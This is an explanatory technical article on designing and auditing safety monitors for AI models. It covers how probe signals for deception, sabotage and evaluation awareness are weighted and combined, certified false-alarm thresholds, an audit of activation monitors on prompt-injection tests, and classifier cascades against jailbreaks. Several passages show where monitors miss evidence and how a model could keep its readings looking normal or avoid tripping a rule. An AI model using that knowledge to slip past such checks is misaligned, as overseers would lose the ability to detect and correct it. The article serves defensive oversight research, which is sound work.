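| Never raises an alarm | 8.8 | 19.4 | 55.6 |

The plain average reverses the order of the two linear probes, giving 35.0% for the mean probe and 15.8% for the moving-average probe. This happens because the plain average gives much more weight to missed attacks, and the mean probe missed almost all of the long attacks.

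The middle column also reverses the order, even though it uses the published weights. Kramár and colleagues print a formula that weights each error rate separately, but their published figures match a calculation that first averages the rates within each of the three categories and then weights the averages. Because there are five rates for missed attacks and only two for ordinary false alarms, the printed formula gives missed attacks 2.5 times as much weight, relative to ordinary false alarms, as the averaged version does. Both versions are defensible, but they rank the two linear probes in opposite orders.

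A monitor that never raises an alarm would score 8.8% (bottom row), so the moving-average probe, with a published score of 8.63%, is barely better than no monitor. That result makes sense if false alarms do as much harm as the weights imply. With the plain average, the same probe looks far better than no monitor.

These calculations don't show which pooling method would perform best under other weights. Kramár and colleagues tuned each probe's threshold to their own weights, so different weights would have changed all nine error rates.

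Their appendix reports one alternative, with a weight of 1 for missed attacks instead of 5. They used it in an earlier version of the work and dropped it because the probes missed too many attacks. Under those weights, the mean still scores better than the moving average, at 1.63% against 3.90% (lower is better). A monitor that never raises an alarm would score 1.9%, so the mean is only slightly better than that and the moving average is worse. A plain average of the error rates in the appendix again favors the moving average, at 17% against 45% for the mean.

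The rolling-means attention probe has the lowest error of the five probes in all three columns, so Kramár and colleagues' choice of it is much more convincing than any ranking of the two linear probes.

### How to audit the weights

An auditor can check a set of weights in six steps:

1. Find out who chose each weight, for what reason, and whether they had already seen the results. Changing a weight afterwards can be reasonable, as in the Gemini study, but the developer should report both versions.
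2. Recalculate at least one published score by hand from its parts. This shows whether the software applies the weights to single signals or to group averages.
3. Compare each signal's nominal weight with its effective weight, separately for harmless and harmful conversations. Report the largest mismatch. In the dean's case, publications should have as much influence as teaching but have only 35% as much.
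4. Calculate the effective number of signals in each group. If twenty deception probes are worth two, the report shouldn't describe their agreement as twenty pieces of evidence.
5. Score a monitor that never raises an alarm and one that always does. If a real monitor barely beats either of them, the weights may be unreasonable or the monitor may be useless.
6. Work out the break-even weight for each comparison that affects a decision, and ask whether a sensible person could choose a weight on the other side of it. For P and Q, the break-even weight of 0.21 is so close to the equal weight of 0.25 that the auditor should report the four-signal comparison as undecided.

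## Choosing the rule that combines the signals

With equal weights, the mean of the four z-scores is higher for P (1.50 against 1.25), but the median is higher for Q (1.5 against 0.5). The two rules differ in compensability, the extent to which good readings can cancel bad ones.

The combining rule can matter more than the weights. In the Technology Achievement Index, different weighting methods moved Korea between second and sixth place. When the OECD manual keeps the weights equal and changes only the rule, Korea comes fifth with the arithmetic mean, ninth with a rule that compares countries in pairs, and sixteenth with the geometric mean. Korea probably ranks so low under the geometric mean because it does very badly on a few of the eight indicators. For example, its figure on the internet indicator is 4.8, while Finland's is 200.2.

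### From full compensation to none

The arithmetic mean allows full compensation, so low readings on some signals can cancel a high reading on another. P's reading on the sabotage-related feature is 5. If its other three readings were −1, −2 and −2, its mean score would be zero, the same as the benign average.

A *power mean* allows less. It raises each reading to a power r, averages the results and takes the r-th root:

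power mean = ((z₁^r + … + zₙ^r) / n)^(1/r)

When r = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Larger values of r give the highest readings more influence, and as r grows the result approaches the maximum. The formula requires readings of zero or more, so the developer must first replace negative z-scores with zero. That step alone stops unusually low readings from cancelling a high one.

Taking the maximum prevents low readings from cancelling a high one, but it ignores every reading except the highest. Q would score 2 whether one of its four signals read 2 or all of them did. A veto rule keeps the mean but sends the case to review if any signal passes its own limit.

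*Counting* gives the number of signals that exceed a limit, and *majority comparison* gives the number that are higher for one checkpoint than for the other. Neither method considers by how much.

| Rule | P | Q | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.50 | 1.25 | P |
| Power mean, r = 2 | 2.55 | 1.50 | P |
| Power mean, r = 10 | 4.35 | 1.87 | P |
| Maximum | 5 | 2 | P |
| Mean, with a veto above 4 | Review | 1.25 | P |
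| Median | 0.5 | 1.5 | Q |
| Number of signals above 1.5 | 1 | 2 | Q |
| Number of signals higher than the other checkpoint's | 1 | 3 | Q |

The three rules that make Q look worse would give the same results if P's highest reading were 2 instead of 5. Counting also depends heavily on the limit. If the developer raises it from 1.5 to 2.5, P has one signal above it and Q has none.

### The geometric-mean trap

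The OECD manual suggests the *geometric mean* as a compromise between full compensation and none. To calculate it for four signals, multiply the readings and take the fourth root. The manual compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on all four indicators. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the geometric mean is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second. This makes sense when high scores are good, because one high score shouldn't hide three low ones.

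In a safety score where high readings are bad, the geometric mean does the opposite of what the developer wants. A checkpoint with one reading of 21 scores 2.14 and looks much safer than a checkpoint that reads 6 on every signal. A single zero hides an alarming reading completely, so P and Q both score 0 because each has at least one signal exactly at the benign average.

The formula also rewards the wrong improvements. Reducing the reading of 21 to 12 lowers the score from 2.14 to 1.86, but leaving it at 21 and reducing one of the harmless readings from 1 to 0.1 lowers the score to 1.20.

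One remedy is to turn the readings into safety scores by subtracting them from a ceiling. With a ceiling of 22, the uneven checkpoint scores 1, 21, 21 and 21, and the even one scores 16 on everything. Their geometric means are 9.8 and 16, so the checkpoint with the extreme reading now correctly looks less safe. But the size of the penalty depends on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, the means are 93.6 and 94, so the penalty almost disappears. A power mean of the original readings with r = 2 needs no ceiling and gives 10.5 for the uneven checkpoint and 6 for the even one, where higher is worse.

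### One strong signal or many weak ones

Which rule detects more depends on whether the evidence is concentrated in one signal or spread across many. Suppose a monitor reads 100 independent signals. In harmless conversations, each signal follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the developer allows false alarms on 1% of these conversations.

For the mean, the calculation goes as follows:

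1. The mean of 100 independent signals has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. The top 1% of a bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above its centre, so the threshold is 0.233.
2. If one signal rises by 4, the mean rises by 0.04, or 0.4 of its standard deviation. The alarm then goes off if a standard normal variable exceeds 2.33 − 0.4 = 1.93, which has a probability of about 3%.
3. If all 100 signals rise by 0.4, the mean rises by four of its standard deviations. The alarm goes off if the variable exceeds 2.33 − 4 = −1.67, which has a probability of about 95%.

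When the score is the maximum signal, all 100 signals must stay below the threshold in 99% of harmless conversations. Each one must therefore stay below it with probability 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.9999, which puts the threshold at 3.72. A signal that has risen by 4 exceeds this threshold about 61% of the time. If every signal rises by 0.4 instead, each has a 0.045% chance of exceeding it, and the chance that at least one does is about 4%.

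| Rule | Detects one signal raised by 4 | Detects all 100 raised by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3% | 95% |
| Maximum | 61% | 4% |
| Number of signals above 1.5 | 1.5% | 49% |
| Fisher's combined p-value | 9% | 91% |
| Mean and maximum together | 55% | 92% |

The counting rule raises an alarm at 14 or more signals, which gives a false positive rate of 0.7%. A threshold of 13 would exceed the 1% allowance. Counting does worse than the mean in both columns, but a single extremely large reading can't make it go wrong.

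The rule in the bottom row splits the false-alarm allowance equally between the mean and the maximum, and triggers an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. The thresholds rise only slightly, to 0.258 and 3.89. Compared with the better single rule in each column, the pair loses 6 percentage points on concentrated evidence and 3 on spread-out evidence. That seems a very good trade-off for an overseer who doesn't know which kind of evidence to expect, and it is the best argument for adding a veto to an average.

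Evidence from internal signals can realistically be concentrated in one or a few of them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the rise in one "toxic persona" feature was enough to separate the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Averaging that feature with 99 others could easily have hidden the rise.

The mean's 95% detection rate for the spread-out case also depends on the signals being independent. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the mean rises from 0.1 to 0.33, and that detection rate drops to 13%. The maximum's 61% detection rate barely changes.

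Weak correlations cause a different problem, since the average may not mean much. In *Step 6*, a set of European Commission training slides, Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna (2019) advise against averaging indicators unless they correlate reasonably well, at roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Their example is the European Systemic Risk Board's dashboard of threats to the financial system. Most pairs of its indicators had no significant correlation, and no pair was significantly correlated at all four dates studied. The data also contained huge outliers. The cost of insuring against a government default averaged 574 on the dashboard's scale but reached 12,447 in one case. An analyst would normally treat such outliers before averaging, but the board built the dashboard to find them.

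### Combining p-values

Between the mean and the maximum lies a family of methods that combine *p-values*. Here a signal's p-value is the share of harmless conversations that read at least as high. The best-known method, from the statistician Ronald Fisher, adds up their logarithms:

Fisher's statistic = −2 × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)

A p-value of 0.5 adds 1.4 to this sum and a p-value of 0.0001 adds 18.4, so one very rare reading can outweigh several ordinary ones. Unlike under the maximum rule, several fairly rare readings can also add up to an alarm. A reassuring signal can offset an alarming one only a little, because no signal can add less than zero. A harmless signal adds 2 on average, so even the most reassuring reading lowers the total by only 2 compared with an average one.

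Fisher's statistic is the average rarity (−log₁₀ p) multiplied by the number of signals and by 4.6, so both rank cases the same way. If the signals are independent, Fisher's statistic also follows a known distribution in harmless conversations (chi-squared, with two degrees of freedom per signal), which shows how often they would reach a given total. Q's average rarity of 1.15 gives a statistic of 21.2, which about 0.7% of harmless conversations would reach. For P, the share is 0.3% if 2 in 10,000 harmless conversations reach its feature activation of 12, and 3% if 50 in 10,000 do.

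With 100 signals, Fisher's method behaves more like the mean than the maximum, detecting only 9% of the cases in which one signal rises by 4. With four signals and the same false-alarm rate, it detects about 78% of those cases, compared with 37% for the mean and 88% for the maximum. The improvement with fewer signals is another reason to group signals by concept before combining them.

The chi-squared distribution for Fisher's statistic is wrong when signals are correlated. Two copies of the same deception probe would contribute the same evidence twice, making the combined p-value far too small. The developer can avoid this by calculating Fisher's statistic for each benign conversation and comparing new cases with those values instead.

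### Comparing checkpoints one signal at a time

Majority comparison, which comes from the theory of elections, treats each signal as a voter that ranks the checkpoints from most to least worrying. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet proposed comparing candidates in pairs, and by his rule Q is more worrying than P by three signals to one. The rule uses only which checkpoint has the higher reading on each signal, so it needs no normalisation but ignores the size of the difference. If P's feature activation rose from 12 to 500, Q would still rank as more worrying by three signals to one.

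Condorcet's contemporary Borda proposed a points system. On each signal, a checkpoint gets one point for every other checkpoint that has a lower reading, and its total is the sum across signals. With only P and Q, Q again scores higher, by three to one. Suppose the developer adds three older checkpoints that all fall between Q and P on the sabotage-related feature and below both of them on everything else. On each of the other three signals, Q gets 4 points and P gets 3. On the sabotage-related feature, P gets 4 and Q gets none. P now has 13 points and Q has 12, so P looks worse, although neither checkpoint has changed.

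In an example from the OECD manual, four countries score 13, 12, 11 and 6 under Borda's rule. When the last country drops out, the other three score 6, 7 and 8, so their order reverses. A developer could exploit this by choosing which old checkpoints to include in the ranking.

Condorcet's rule doesn't have this problem when comparing a given pair, but it can produce a cycle with three or more candidates. In Condorcet's own example with 60 voters, a beats b by 33 to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25. A later refinement by John Kemeny and others scores each possible ordering by adding up the votes that agree with it on each pair. The ordering b, c, a wins with 42 + 27 + 35 = 104, which amounts to ignoring the narrowest majority. Ten candidates have 3,628,800 possible orderings, so large comparisons need a more efficient search than scoring every one.

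No new voting rule will remove all of these problems. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, a rule based only on rankings can't always produce a consistent overall order while meeting three mild conditions. The conditions are that the overall order ranks one candidate above another whenever every voter does, that the order of any two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two, and that the rule doesn't simply copy one voter. Borda's rule breaks the second condition, and Condorcet's rule sometimes fails to give a consistent order.

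Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of z-scores, because these averages use the sizes of the readings as well as their order. But the developer has to assume that one standard deviation is equally worrying on every signal, or choose weights that correct for the differences.

### What a weight means

Experts who give deception twice the weight of attention loss probably mean that deception is twice as important. Munda and Nardo (2005) argue in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that a weighted sum can't express this.

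In a weighted sum, a rise of wⱼ / wᵣ units on signal r cancels a fall of one unit on signal j. The ratio of two weights is therefore an exchange rate between signals, and it depends on their units. Suppose a sustainability index treats one percentage point of protected species as worth €100 million of national income. If the index switches to income per person, the same trade-off might become one percentage point for €100 per person. The ratio of the weights would then change from 100,000,000 to 100, even though people's views on the importance of wildlife had not changed. Munda and Nardo conclude that importance and exchange rates differ, and that weights expressing importance require a non-compensatory rule of Condorcet's type.

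Normalisation doesn't solve this, because the exchange rate between the signals then depends on their standard deviations, where it is harder to see. With equal weights on z-scores, one unit on the deception logit counts as much as 2 units of activation on the sabotage-related feature. Removing the one harmless conversation in which that feature reached 50 would lower this to 1.3 units.

The argument about what weights in a sum mean is convincing, but the proposed solution is less attractive for a safety score. Under a weighted majority comparison, each signal's whole weight goes to the checkpoint that reads higher on it. P would look worse than Q only if the sabotage-related feature had more than half the total weight. The OECD manual advises against giving any signal that much, since it would then decide every comparison by itself. So within the recommended limits, no weights could make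 P look worse, however high its sabotage-related feature reads. Munda and Nardo acknowledge that this kind of rule may lose information about intensity, which is often the information that matters in AI oversight.

Munda and Nardo also describe a consistent way to set weights for a sum, which is to ask directly about exchange rates between the signals. Four signals require three answers. Suppose an overseer says that a rise of one standard deviation in the deception probe is as worrying as a rise of one on the sabotage-related feature, or two on either attention loss or evaluation awareness. The weights must then be 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives P a score of 2.0 and Q a score of 1.17. These questions are harder to answer than "how important is deception?", but an overseer who can't answer them probably shouldn't use a weighted sum. Munda and Nardo also say that the method doesn't work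 if the readings are uncertain.

*The Ordinal Input for Cardinal Output Approach of Non-compensatory Composite Indicators* (Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues, 2019) calls the notion of a non-compensatory rule "rather delicate". In the strict definition from the 1970s, a rule is non-compensatory if the order of two options depends only on which criteria favour each of them. Under mild assumptions, the only kind of rule that meets this definition and always gives a complete and consistent ranking is one that ranks options by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. Internal signals rarely tie exactly, so such a rule would in practice rank checkpoints by a single signal. Q looks worse on the deception probe and P looks worse on the sabotage-related feature, so their order would depend on which signal was ranked as most important. Greco and colleagues point out that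 relying on one criterion in this way defeats the purpose of a composite indicator.

They therefore propose a looser definition, under which Borda's points system counts as non-compensatory because it uses only rankings. The OECD manual calls the same system fully compensatory, because a high position on one indicator can make up for a low position on another. Bouyssou's *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* (1986), on decisions with several criteria, offers four definitions of non-compensation. So an auditor shouldn't rely on the label, and would learn more by asking how low the other signals would have to read before a case with a sabotage reading of 5 dropped below the alarm threshold.

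### Logical rules over named concepts

Sums also assume that each signal adds the same amount of concern regardless of the other signals' values. The OECD manual gives an example from air pollution where this assumption fails. In laboratory experiments, several acidifying gases together harmed plants considerably more than the sum of their separate effects. Internal signals may interact in the same way. A model that represents both "threat" and "taxation" may be helping with a scam, though either concept alone is usually harmless.

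Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, use logical rules to capture such combinations. They trained a small neural network to read a model's attention outputs and detect 23 concepts, such as "threaten", "build trust" and "payment tools". A concept counts as present if it has appeared at any point in the conversation. Nine rules then combine the concepts:

| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
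| Tax scam | Threaten AND taxation |
| Phishing | Create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information) |
| Election propaganda | Create content AND electoral politics |
| Online shopping scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any of seven instructions, such as "buy" or "send" |

An OR works like a maximum, since one high reading is enough to trigger the rule. An AND works like a minimum, so one low reading can cancel any number of high ones. If "taxation" has a probability of 0.99 and "threaten" has 0.10, the tax rule doesn't fire. The geometric mean is dangerous because it also lets one low reading cancel high ones, but in an AND rule this behaviour is intentional and visible to anyone who reads the rule.

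To test the rules on Mistral-7B, Rozenfeld and colleagues generated 150 misuse conversations for each of the nine categories and held out 50 of them to set thresholds. They also generated 500 harmless conversations per category on closely related subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier to recognise the misuse categories directly from the activations. The classifier had an average AUROC of 0.97 and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless conversations, including 35% of those related to phishing. The rules had an average AUROC of 0.99 and a false positive rate below 1%.

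That false positive rate was higher on some more ordinary text. The rules flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of chats, but only 0.8% in a collection of everyday dialogues. A monitor that flags one in eleven ordinary chats would be of little use by itself. Some of the rules look too broad. For example, a student who asks for help with an essay about an election would seem to meet both conditions of the propaganda rule. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so the results on the main test probably also overstate how well the rules work.

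An AND rule can also miss real cases. The tax rule missed 14% of the English-language scams, and it can't catch a polite scam in which the model never represents a threat. Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest that an attacker would struggle to suppress one of the required concepts without spoiling the attack, but they leave testing this to future work.

The rules still worked when Rozenfeld and colleagues diluted harmful conversations with innocent chatter. They caught more than 85% in every category, while GPT-4, judging the text, caught only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% of those about election propaganda. The rules presumably held up partly because a concept stays marked as present once it has appeared, whereas an average would shrink as the conversation got longer.

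Logical rules could also handle evaluation awareness, for example by accepting a low deception reading only if evaluation awareness is low too. But such rules don't rank checkpoints, so an overseer who has to choose between two flagged ones still needs the readings.

### A precedent from hospitals

Doctors have used a sum with a veto for years. The National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians introduced in 2012, helps hospital staff notice patients who are getting worse. Under the College's *Chart 1* (2017), a nurse gives each of six vital signs 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. A patient with a pulse of 135 and otherwise normal signs has a total of 3. A patient with slightly abnormal breathing, oxygen, pulse and temperature can reach 5 without scoring 3 on any sign.

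A total of 5 or more triggers an urgent assessment. A single score of 3 triggers a milder response, even when the total is below 5. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017), the nurse starts hourly monitoring and tells the medical team, who decide whether to do more. A veto therefore doesn't have to trigger the same response as a high total. In an AI company, it could just prompt someone to read the text around the extreme reading.

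It is unclear whether the veto is worth the trouble. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015) studied 942,887 sets of vital signs from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth (*Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores…*). They counted death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours as bad outcomes.

| Trigger | Calls to a doctor per day | Bad outcomes detected per day | Share detected |
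|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 220 | 2.99 | 93.6% |
| Total of 5 or more, or any single score of 3 | 307 | 3.08 | 96.3% |

The veto added 87 calls a day and detected one more bad outcome about every eleven days, or nearly 1,000 extra calls per additional detection, compared with about 74 calls per detection for the total alone. The odds of a bad outcome were about a quarter as high for patients whose total of 3 came from a single sign as for patients with a total of 5. Among patients with the same total, a single score of 3 seemed to indicate slightly more risk than several lower scores, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

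Jarvis and colleagues suggest reserving vetoes for more extreme readings, perhaps at the level where one sign indicates as much risk as a total score of 5. The existing limits are fairly mild. A systolic blood pressure of 90 scores 3, and so does one of 60, although the second patient is presumably in much more danger. The study covers only one hospital, where staff could call for help whenever they were worried. They may have been quicker to treat patients with one obviously abnormal sign, which would make such signs look less dangerous than they are.

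Another reason to be careful about applying this result to AI is that serious illness tends to disturb several vital signs at once, which is when a sum works best. A model that has learned one specific kind of sabotage might show it in only one feature. Unlike a patient, it might also have learned to keep its other readings normal.

The hospital rules also cover missing readings. If a ward lacks the equipment for one measurement, the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) tells staff to calculate the total anyway and mark it as incomplete. But if staff have the equipment and can't get a reading, they should respond immediately, since the failure may be a sign of danger. An AI developer could also respond immediately when a probe that normally works returns nothing.

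For most safety scores, a sensible design is to average the signals within each concept, combine the concepts with Fisher's method, and add a veto for each concept. The European Skills Index, for example, also mixes rules, using an arithmetic mean within each dimension and a geometric mean across dimensions. The developer should set the veto limits from benign readings so that the vetoes together use no more than half of the false-alarm allowance.

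P's reading of 12 on the sabotage-related feature may or may not pass such a limit. If 50 in 10,000 benign conversations reach 12, a veto at that level would use up half of a 1% allowance, leaving nothing for vetoes on the other three signals. If only 2 in 10,000 do, the veto would use little of the allowance, and someone should read the conversations that produced P's reading before the checkpoint goes any further.

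## Turning the score into an alarm

With equal weights on z-scores, P scores 1.50 and Q scores 1.25. An overseer still needs a threshold to decide whether either score is high enough to justify a review, and a score that ranks cases well may not have a useful threshold.

AUROC is the average share of harmless cases that a harmful case outranks. Suppose every harmful case outranks exactly 92% of the harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.92. If the overseer tolerates false alarms on only 5% of harmless cases, a harmful case has to outrank 95% of them to trigger the alarm, so the alarm misses every harmful case.

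A probe can become a better alarm even as its AUROC falls. In an exploratory test, Gao took a probe that predicts refusals and retrained it to focus on false positive rates of up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold intended to give a 10% false positive rate, its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its actual false positive rate fell. A similar attempt at 5% reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

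### Repeated chances of a false alarm

Suppose one alarm covers a task with n readings, and each reading on a harmless task has a probability p of exceeding the threshold.

1. A single reading stays below the threshold with probability 1 − p.
2. If the readings are independent, all n stay below it with probability (1 − p)^n.
3. The task therefore sets off a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

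The table uses p = 5%. Its last two columns give the limits when the readings may depend on each other.

| Readings per task | Independent readings | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 5% | 50% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 5% | 100% |

The false positive rate per task is lowest, at p, when all the readings in a task always cross the threshold together. It is highest, at n × p, when no task ever has more than one reading above the threshold. The real rate is somewhere between these limits, and the developer can't work out where from the false positive rate per reading, however much data went into estimating it. To set the threshold, the developer has to group the readings by task and use the highest reading from each harmless task.

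The same growth can distort a comparison of checkpoints. If the developer tests P on twenty conversations and Q on ten, P has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm and Q a 40% chance, even if both are harmless.

Setting the threshold per task limits false alarms, but it can greatly lower the detection rate. Gao recalculated the AgentDojo results with one, three, five and ten attempts per alarm, setting a new threshold each time for 5% false alarms. The text-based monitor's detection rate fell from 36% to 19%, 9% and 5%. The 36% figure is based on only 14 harmful cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

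### Certified thresholds

Setting a threshold the obvious way, at the score that 5% of a sample of harmless cases exceed, often gives a true false positive rate above 5%. This happens because the top scores in a sample are about as likely to be too low as too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method on 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 harmless cases, and the true rate was above 5% in roughly half of them. Cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and averages the results, did no better.

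A *certified threshold* is strict enough that the developer can be, say, 95% confident of staying within the limit. The simplest version uses the highest score among m harmless cases:

1. Let c be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. A threshold below c produces too many false alarms.
2. The highest of the m scores is below c only if all m of them are. If the cases are independent, this has probability 0.95^m.
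3. For 95% confidence, 0.95^m must be at most 0.05. This requires m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the developer needs at least 59 harmless cases.

For a limit of 10%, the same calculation gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 cases. A limit of 1% requires 299 cases, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

With more cases than the minimum, the developer can use a lower-ranked score and catch more. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, also describe a weaker guarantee, which holds the false positive rate to 5% on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. It needs only 19 harmless cases. This is how the three methods compare with 100 harmless cases and no tied scores:

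| Method | Threshold | Average false positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow 5% of the sample to exceed it | 6th-highest score | 5.9% | 62% |
| Guarantee on average | 5th-highest score | 5.0% | 44% |
| Guarantee with 95% confidence | 2nd-highest score | 2.0% | 4% |

The average guarantee is reasonable for a developer who resets the threshold often, because the errors average out across resets. A developer who sets it once and relies on it for months should use the 95% version.

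Whether P and Q trigger an alarm can depend on this choice. Suppose each one's readings come from a single conversation, and the six highest average z-scores among 100 benign conversations are 1.6, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The first method sets the threshold at 1.0, so both P and Q trigger the alarm. The 95% method sets it at 1.4, so only P does. If the developer had 59 benign conversations, including the one that scored 1.6, the 95% method would set the threshold at 1.6 and neither would trigger the alarm.

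A certificate is valid only if the harmless cases resemble real use and are independent, so ten rewordings of one prompt don't count as ten cases. The certificate also lapses when the model changes, and Duan recommends rechecking monitors by default after any change to the model's weights. Even a valid certificate doesn't guarantee that the alarm catches anything.

Detection depends mostly on the signal. Schirmer and colleagues found that a single threshold worked about as well as more complicated statistical tests at spotting wrong answers to maths problems, and raised the alarm earlier. They then replaced the scores from a separate checking model with the answering model's own token probabilities, which required no extra computation to collect. This change reduced detection from over 90% to around 50%, with false alarms near 30%.

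### An audit of four activation monitors

Gao's 2026 audit applied certified thresholds in four settings. The first used McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. The second involved predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, before it had written anything. The third was the AgentDojo test, in which one alarm covers ten attempts at a task. The fourth involved predicting whether an agent would fail a task in SuiteCRM, a web application for managing customers.

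In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used only visible text, one that used activations, and a joint monitor that used both. Gao used separate data to set thresholds for false positive rates of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence, then kept them fixed for the test. Each pair of figures below gives the false positive rate and then the detection rate.

| Setting and monitor | Negative cases used to set the threshold | AUROC | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
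|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, joint | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Refusals, joint | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 100 | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, activations at the last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 100 | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
| Web tasks, joint | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

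The web-task monitor failed before the test began because it had only 23 negative cases, fewer than the 29 needed for even the 10% limit. Gao's procedure therefore never raises an alarm. A careless report could present the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success, but Gao reports it as an abstention.

The AgentDojo monitor that caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% threshold could plausibly have a true detection rate as high as 9%, which would still be very poor.

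At the 10% threshold, the two AgentDojo monitors that Gao had chosen as the main ones exceeded their certified false positive limit of 8.9%. The activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%) and the joint monitor on 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had resembled the earlier ones, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets of cases came from different user tasks, and evidently differed in a way that affected the false positive rate. False alarms can also be concentrated in one type of task, which an overall rate doesn't show. At the 5% threshold, the text monitor raised only two, but both were in tasks involving the messaging app Slack, where they affected 14% of the harmless cases.

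The high-stakes and refusal monitors did much better, although both fell short of the 80% detection rate that Gao required. For high-stakes conversations, part of the shortfall came from having only 69 cases to set the threshold. The threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 2.3% and caught 74.2% of high-stakes conversations, so a developer with more data could probably have used it and stayed within the 5% limit. For refusals, more data would have helped less, because even an uncertified 5% threshold raised the activation monitor's detection rate only from 71.9% to 74.8%.

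At the 5% threshold, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection from 37.7% to 64.2% for high-stakes conversations and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals. But the text monitor for high-stakes conversations was a simple word-based one, and a stronger one might have closed the gap. In McKenzie and colleagues' own tests, the best language-model monitor caught 55% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 43% for the best probe.

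The audit shows convincingly that AUROC isn't enough, but it gives little evidence of how often activation monitors fail in general. Gao planned only the AgentDojo and web-task tests in advance, and both used one layer of a single 7-billion-parameter model. AgentDojo covered one kind of attack. For the other two settings, Gao had already seen earlier results on the same data. Some of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, although detection was similar (70.7%) on the 762 that didn't. Nobody tried to evade the monitors, and Gao didn't measure the effects of false alarms.

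### Using the score to choose what gets a closer look

Even an alarm that meets a 5% limit on false alarms is often too inaccurate to act on alone. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and the alarm catches 64% of harmful conversations. Among 100,000 conversations, it catches 64 harmful ones and raises 4,995 false alarms. Blocking every flagged conversation would annoy many users, but a slower, more accurate monitor could check the flagged ones with about a twentieth of the compute needed to check all 100,000.

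This arrangement is called a *cascade*. A false alarm from the cheap monitor now costs only some computing, so the developer can set its threshold low enough to catch nearly all harmful cases. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost per conversation as:

total cost = cost of the cheap monitor + f × cost of the expensive one

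Here f is the share of harmless conversations that the first monitor passes on to the second. If the first is a probe that uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, the second is a classifier that uses as much as the main model, and f is 5%, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of the main model's compute. In their tests, cascades cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

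Anthropic's main safeguard against requests for help with weapons, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, is a cascade. A probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the whole exchange, and the system combines their logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

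If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the combined score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75. During a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges, and the full system would have refused 5.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three others. In the table, a vulnerability means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

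| System | Relative computing cost | Vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

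The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalates about 10% of traffic, so the cascade without a probe uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. With a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the fraction falls to about 0.055, about an eighth as much.

The evidence for better protection is weaker. The probe system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single attack. If the system were only as secure as the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would still turn up one vulnerability or none about half the time.

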